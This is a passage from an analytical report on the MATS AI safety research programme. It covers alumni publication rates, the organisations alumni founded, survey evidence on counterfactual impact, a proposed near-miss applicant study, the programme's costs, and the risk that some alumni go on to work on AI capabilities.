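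More recent figures come from a publication tracker in the unsigned May 2026 analysis. The table shows how many scholars had at least one publication. Scholars who took part more than once appear under their latest cohort or extension.

| Cohort | Published, no extension | Published, with extension |
|---|---|---|
| Winter 2023-24 | 14 of 26 (54%) | 19 of 25 (76%) |
| Summer 2024 | 26 of 42 (62%) | 31 of 33 (94%) |
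| Winter 2024-25 | 19 of 27 (70%) | 37 of 46 (80%) |
| Summer 2025 | 10 of 21 (48%) | 47 of 75 (63%) |
| Winter 2025-26 | 12 of 87 (14%) | – |

MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* points out that the Winter 2025-26 scholars had had only about six months to publish, compared with about two years for those from Summer 2024. Their low rate is therefore not a sign of a weak cohort. But time can't explain every difference between cohorts. Across both columns, 76% of the Summer 2024 scholars had published, compared with 65% of the previous cohort, who had had longer. The tracker may be missing papers, or the two cohorts' projects may have differed.

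In every cohort with figures for both groups, scholars who did an extension published more often than those who did not. They had extra months to finish a paper, but MATS had also chosen them for the extension, so part of the gap is probably a selection effect.

The total output is easier for outsiders to check, because MATS keeps a public list of papers. In the Summer 2026 call, MATS reported over 150 papers with more than 7,400 citations and an h-index of 37, which means that 37 of the papers had at least 37 citations each. That is about a quarter of the papers, which is impressive for a programme that began in late 2021. However, scholars often wrote these papers with their mentors, some of whom were already well-known researchers with productive teams, so the total doesn't show how much of the work the scholars did.

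### New organisations

Alumni have founded dozens of organisations, by MATS's count. In the 2024 survey, 16 respondents described an important outcome other than a job or publication, and several of these were new research organisations:

- Apollo Research, which Hobbhahn leads. He took part in Winter 2022-23.
- Timaeus, which studies how AI systems develop during training. Its executive director, Jesse Hoogland, was in the same cohort and stayed for the extension.
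- Cadenza Labs, an alignment research organisation.
- PRISM Eval, whose co-founder Quentin Feuillade-Montixi built an automated system for provoking bad behaviour from AI models.

The extension follow-up adds Decode Research, and MATS names other organisations in its recent calls, such as Simplex, Leap Labs and Theorem. Some founders give MATS much of the credit, but whether they are right depends on what they would have done without it.

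MATS says that about 10% of alumni have co-founded something, but its definition varies. In the Winter 2025-26 call, the figure covers only alumni who graduated before 2025 and counts only start-ups that are still active. In a January 2026 post for applicants, MATS applied the figure to all alumni, counted "AI safety organizations or research teams", and put the total at more than 30 initiatives. A research team could be a new group inside an existing institution, which is usually much easier to start than a company.

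These numbers are hard to reconcile. Ten per cent of the roughly 270 alumni from before 2025 is 27 people, fewer than the 30 initiatives, even though an organisation often has more than one founder. The 30 probably include some initiatives that later alumni started, or some that the stricter definition would exclude. A list of the initiatives with founders and dates would resolve the discrepancy.

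Some founders have also moved on, which doesn't mean that their first organisations failed. Feuillade-Montixi has since started another company, WeaveMind. Thomas Larsen, who was in two early cohorts, founded the Center for AI Policy, which campaigned for AI safety legislation, and now works as a researcher at the AI Futures Project. A count of new organisations doesn't show how long they last, how many people they employ or how good their research is. If a few alumni account for most of MATS's impact, as its staff expect, those details matter more than whether the total is 27 or 30.

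## Whether MATS caused these outcomes

Most of the evidence that MATS changed its alumni's careers comes from asking the alumni. In the 2024 survey, 78% said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. Only 49 of the 72 respondents had published alignment research, so the 78% is probably a share of those 49, or about 38 people. The figure also combines two quite different answers, since a paper that "possibly" would not have happened may well have appeared anyway.

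Fewer alumni reported a gain in speed or quality: 10% said MATS had brought their publication forward by more than six months, 14% said by one to six months, and 8% said it had made the work much better. Some answers are hard to interpret. One alumnus, who had organised two conferences, said they probably wouldn't have happened without MATS, but also that MATS had sped them up both by less than six months and by more than six months.

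Eight percent of alumni said MATS had contributed nothing to their progress through hiring rounds, while 49% said it had improved their skills and 38% said it had given them credentials employers could recognise. In the 2025 alumni survey, 32 people credited MATS with better skills, 30 with a stronger CV, 24 with professional contacts and 21 with a reference from their mentor. The written summary in MATS's unsigned analysis ranks skills below contacts and credentials, but skills rank first in the table. The order matters because better skills add to what the field can do, whereas a stronger CV may mainly help its owner beat other applicants.

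The strongest claims for MATS's impact are about new organisations. Marius Hobbhahn told MATS that Apollo Research would not exist without the programme. Jesse Hoogland said that something like Timaeus's research agenda would probably have come about anyway, but that MATS brought it forward by more than a year.

Hobbhahn gave a fuller account to Asya Bergal, who works at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a major funder of MATS. In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026), Bergal quotes him as saying that MATS gave him time to develop an agenda, run experiments and find his first colleagues. But he also credited personal grants, people who urged him to try, and the donors who provided Apollo's starting capital. If Apollo needed both MATS and a grant to exist, each could truthfully be credited with all of it. Adding up such credit across programmes would therefore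 count Apollo several times.

Bergal's team also surveyed 329 people in 2023 who worked on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to, and asked them to name the four biggest influences on their careers. Only six named MATS, compared with 82 who named a university group and 66 who named the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours. Bergal warned that her team had found respondents ad hoc and that the answers mainly reflected 2020 to 2022, when MATS had barely started. The low count is therefore weak evidence against MATS, but it fits the idea that people usually come to MATS after something else has drawn them to the field. Ryan Kidd, who took part in the MATS pilot and now runs the programme, ranked seven influences on his own career for Bergal, with his university group first and the MATS research phase last.

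### What scholars would otherwise have done

MATS also asked scholars in both 2023 cohorts what they would have done without the program. The summer scholars' most likely alternatives were a job at a technology company, independent study and independent research. Thirteen would probably have done research with a mentor elsewhere, and ten of them were students. Only 17 scholars answered an optional question about how useful their summer would have been without MATS. Nine said "somewhat less" and eight said "much less".

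In the winter cohort, 24% of scholars said that if not for MATS, they would have done alignment research without a mentor, and 13% said they would have done it with one. Another 21% would have worked at a technology company outside alignment, and 13% would have taken classes. If each scholar picked only one answer, as instructed, 37% would have been doing alignment research that winter anyway. MATS may have made them better or faster researchers, but it didn't bring them into the field. It is more likely to have brought in the scholars who would have worked at technology companies, although some of them might have moved into AI safety a year later.

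Some alumni thought MATS had set them back. When MATS asked about negative effects on their careers, many said there were none, but it published seven critical answers. One alumnus thought they might have improved more as an engineer by staying in their previous job. Another had slightly strained relations with their PhD supervisor by leaving to work on something unrelated. A third was less than 70% sure that moving into technical research because of MATS was good. One found the experience slightly negative overall and felt out of place in the AI safety community afterward. MATS didn't say how common such views were.

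### An audit of 17 programmes

Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist new to AI safety, audited 17 of the field's talent programmes in 2026, including MATS. None had published data on any comparison group, such as a follow-up of rejected applicants. Two had published the response rate for the survey behind their claims, and one had published a full cost per outcome. None had fixed its measures of success before a cohort began. She considered MATS one of the most transparent of the 17.

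In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay noted the same gap. He called a fellowship's counterfactual impact the "Golden Egg" and wrote that several fellowship leaders badly wanted to know theirs.

Thomas-Walters argued that an alumnus's job counts as growth for the field only if the person would not have entered the field without the programme and the employer could not have filled the post with someone equally good. In a hypothetical cohort of 100 scholars, 80 end up working in AI safety, but 60 of them would have done so without the programme. Employers could have filled half of the other 20 posts with equally good candidates. The programme's contribution is then about ten extra researchers, plus whatever the ten displaced candidates go on to do in the field.

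Surveys of alumni address only the first test. None of the 17 programmes had published anything on the second, which requires asking employers. Thomas-Walters suggested asking hiring managers, when they make a hire, who the other finalists were and what they would have done without the successful candidate.

The answer probably depends on the job. She cited an estimate by Weronika Żurek that 2,000 to 2,500 people would finish AI safety research programmes in 2026, which suggests plenty of competition for junior posts. But Kidd has said that employers struggle to find people who meet their standards. An alumnus who fills a post that would have stayed empty easily passes the second test, as does a founder who creates new posts. MATS might also help employers without changing who works in the field, because they can use admission to the programme to screen applicants faster.

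Thomas-Walters emphasised the 30% of alumni who would have taken part without a stipend. She argued that such motivated people are the most likely to have got into alignment research on their own, so MATS may be "measuring its selection function and reporting it as its treatment effect". But motivation is only one reason to come unpaid. Alumni who named low figures in the stipend survey also mentioned savings, jobs to return to, and the free housing and food. Some may have valued the training enough to give up pay for it, which would count in MATS's favour.

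### Comparing scholars with near-miss applicants

To find out how much is selection, Thomas-Walters proposed comparing scholars with *near-miss applicants*, people rejected just below the admission cutoff. The study would work as follows:

1. Define success before looking at anyone's career. She suggested full-time work on AI safety 18 months after the admissions decision, with publications as a second measure.
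2. Take the old application scores and find the cutoff.
3. Look up the careers of people just above and just below it, using LinkedIn and conference proceedings, so that nobody has to answer a survey.
4. Plot success against application score on each side of the cutoff, and measure any jump at the cutoff itself. If there are too few people for this, compare the success rates of the two groups.

Statisticians call the full version a regression discontinuity design. Selection is noisy enough that applicants with almost the same score should be almost equally able, so it would be hard to explain a sudden jump in success at the cutoff by anything other than admission. Thomas-Walters said programmes would need fresh consent or a documented legal basis to use applicants' details, because applicants supplied them for another purpose.

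In the online discussion of the audit, one commenter worried that MATS could run such a study privately and publish it only if the results were good. Another recommended publicly registering the definitions and analysis beforehand, and having the careers classified by someone who didn't know which applicants had been admitted.

MATS's admissions process makes the design harder to apply than Thomas-Walters suggested. In Summer 2026, according to MATS's unsigned analysis, applicants for empirical research received a score weighted 50% on research skills, 35% on technical execution and 15% on soft skills. Roughly the top 600 could then apply to particular mentors, who ranked them, and MATS made about 120 offers. The numerical cutoff decided who reached the mentors, and most people just above it didn't get in. If MATS raised a scholar's chance of working in the field by 20 percentage points,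 but only one in ten people just above the cutoff became scholars, people just above and just below it would differ by only two points. A better comparison would be between the last people each mentor made offers to and the first on the waiting list.

Rejected applicants may also get in later. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that 569 of about 2,200 applicants for Summer 2026 said they had applied before. If many near-miss applicants later join MATS or a similar programme, the gap between accepted and rejected applicants will shrink even if the training works well. The study would still show what a person gains by getting in now, but it would understate what the field would lose if all such programmes closed.

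Sample size is another problem. In an invented example with 60 people in each group, 48 scholars (80%) and 42 near-miss applicants (70%) work in AI safety 18 months later. The difference is ten points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 5 points in favour of the rejected group to 25 points in favour of the scholars, which is compatible with both no effect and a very large one. A study would need about 290 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of this size. If 30 people on each side of the cutoff in each cohort were similar enough to compare, that would take about ten cohorts. Thomas-Walters recognised the problem and recommended pooling several programmes, although the result would be less informative about any one of them.

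### Kidd's replies

Kidd replied that MATS's main goal is to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible, not to get people hired who otherwise wouldn't have been. MATS deliberately picks the strongest applicants. He presumed they would skip MATS if they had a better option, since it pays modestly and is less prestigious than a job at a leading safety organisation. In an earlier comment, he described the realistic alternative to MATS as junior researchers getting funding, moving to a research hub and hoping a mentor answers their emails.

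If he's right, a comparison at 18 months could miss much of the benefit, because a scholar might start work a year before a similar rejected applicant and both would still count as successes. Thomas-Walters answered that speed makes the study easier, because researchers can compare the time to a first job between the groups. She wanted to check MATS's 10% and 14% figures this way, but those figures are about publications, so the right comparison is the time to a first paper.

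Kidd's other objections were mainly to another commenter's suggestion that MATS run a true randomised trial by holding a lottery among its best applicants for one round. Kidd replied that mentors are volunteers and MATS's main client, that they choose the scholars, and that the best mentors want to work only with the best applicants. He thought that, with perhaps only a few years until artificial general intelligence, admitting even slightly weaker scholars could waste time the field can't spare. He added that the most important results, such as new organisations and leading roles, typically take 6 to 18 months to appear.

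These objections to a lottery are reasonable, but they mostly don't apply to a retrospective study. As Thomas-Walters pointed out, such a study would not change admissions or ask mentors to take anyone they hadn't chosen. The delay isn't an obstacle for older cohorts either, since everyone admitted up to Winter 2024-25 has already had more than 18 months.

Kidd also said that Coefficient Giving had done several highly detailed investigations of MATS's impact but had never published them. He first suggested that these might be better than an independent analysis. He later wrote that a capable independent team would be better, but that few people understand AI safety strategy well enough, and that he would fund such a team himself if it weren't a conflict of interest. One critic objected that a funder's job is to choose between possible grants, not to measure what a programme caused. Kidd didn't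 say whether the investigations used a comparison group, so they give outsiders little reason to change their minds.

### The long-tail objection

Several people asked whether a near-miss study would focus on the wrong scholars. If one or two people in a cohort of 60 account for half its impact, they were probably far above the cutoff. A staff member at ML4Good, which runs AI safety training camps, said the organisation ran its programme mostly for the best three of about 15 participants, and that the lowest-rated people it admitted had never turned out to be among the best.

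Thomas-Walters replied that outstanding applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help, so a programme may make the most difference near the cutoff. She accepted that her design would measure the effect only there. The design could help a funder decide whether MATS should take 70 scholars instead of 60, but not whether MATS should exist.

Hobbhahn's case complicates her first point. According to Bergal, he was already doing AI safety research on the side, with a grant, before he joined MATS. He might well have worked in AI safety anyway, so a study that recorded only whether people worked in the field would show no effect of MATS on him. But if his own account is right, MATS led to a new research organisation. A near-miss study would need to record founding and leadership as well as employment, and even then it would probably include too few founders to support a conclusion.

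### Money and mentors' time

When raising money for the 2026 programmes, Kidd put the cost of each additional scholar at $40,800. The cost of each additional researcher is higher, and depends on what share of the extra scholars work in AI safety because of MATS, which is unknown. It is $204,000 if the share is one in five, and $816,000 if it is one in twenty.

Neither figure includes the research that mentors give up. In Winter 2023-24, 74% of mentors who answered said that mentoring took time from projects they were already pursuing, and 26% said they would have spent some of that time on projects they otherwise had no time for. At the median of two hours per scholar per week, 63 scholars would need about 1,260 hours of mentoring over ten weeks, or more than 30 full working weeks, not counting the time spent choosing them. Mentors get research help and practice at supervising in return.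 Some would have mentored for another programme if MATS hadn't existed, so their own research would have lost time anyway.

### Alumni who work on capabilities

MATS could also do harm by training people who then make AI systems more powerful. In May 2023, MATS argued that adding one typical scholar to safety work would offset adding five to ten typical capabilities researchers. It reasoned that most capabilities researchers do unimportant work, such as image generation, and that safety has more easy problems left. On that assumption, even a cohort that produced one to five capabilities researchers would do far more good than harm.

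In a later comment, apparently from 2026, someone who seems to work at MATS (they refer to "our alumni") put the break-even point nearer to 100 capabilities researchers per safety researcher, though they thought ten was also defensible. They added that MATS's career data showed eight alumni in safety jobs for every one in capabilities. That is about 11% in capabilities, much more than the 1.4% in the 2024 survey, although the two sources may define the categories differently.

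A ratio of eight safety hires to one capabilities hire looks excellent at either exchange rate. If ten capabilities hires cancel out one safety hire, those nine hires are together worth 7.9 safety hires. MATS would do net harm only if one capabilities hire did more harm than eight safety hires did good. But the exchange rate is a guess, and participants in the discussion disagreed about the reasoning behind it.

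One defender of MATS gave a hypothetical example in which there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and adding 500 to each group improves the ratio from 10:1 to 7:1. This assumes that the ratio is what matters. If the danger depends more on how soon very powerful systems arrive, 500 extra capabilities researchers could make things worse even as the ratio improves.

Another participant argued that alignment methods that work on today's systems can also speed up capabilities, without solving the problems that more powerful systems will pose. If so, some of the eight safety hires may need to be counted as capabilities hires. A third noted that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic arose partly from earlier efforts to get people to work on AI risk. Defenders replied that anyone who blames those efforts for the companies should also credit them with the wider movement to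 make AI safe.

The exchange rate also compares typical researchers, but MATS expects a few exceptional people to account for most of its impact. If the same is true of capabilities research, one exceptional alumnus at a frontier lab could matter more than many ordinary ones.

MATS also argued in its defense that most scholars would have worked in AI or machine learning anyway. That reduces its responsibility for alumni in capabilities jobs, but it also reduces its credit for alumni who were already heading for safety jobs. MATS would deserve the most credit for scholars who would otherwise have worked on capabilities but chose safety instead. A near-miss study could estimate how often this happens by recording both capabilities and safety jobs in both groups.
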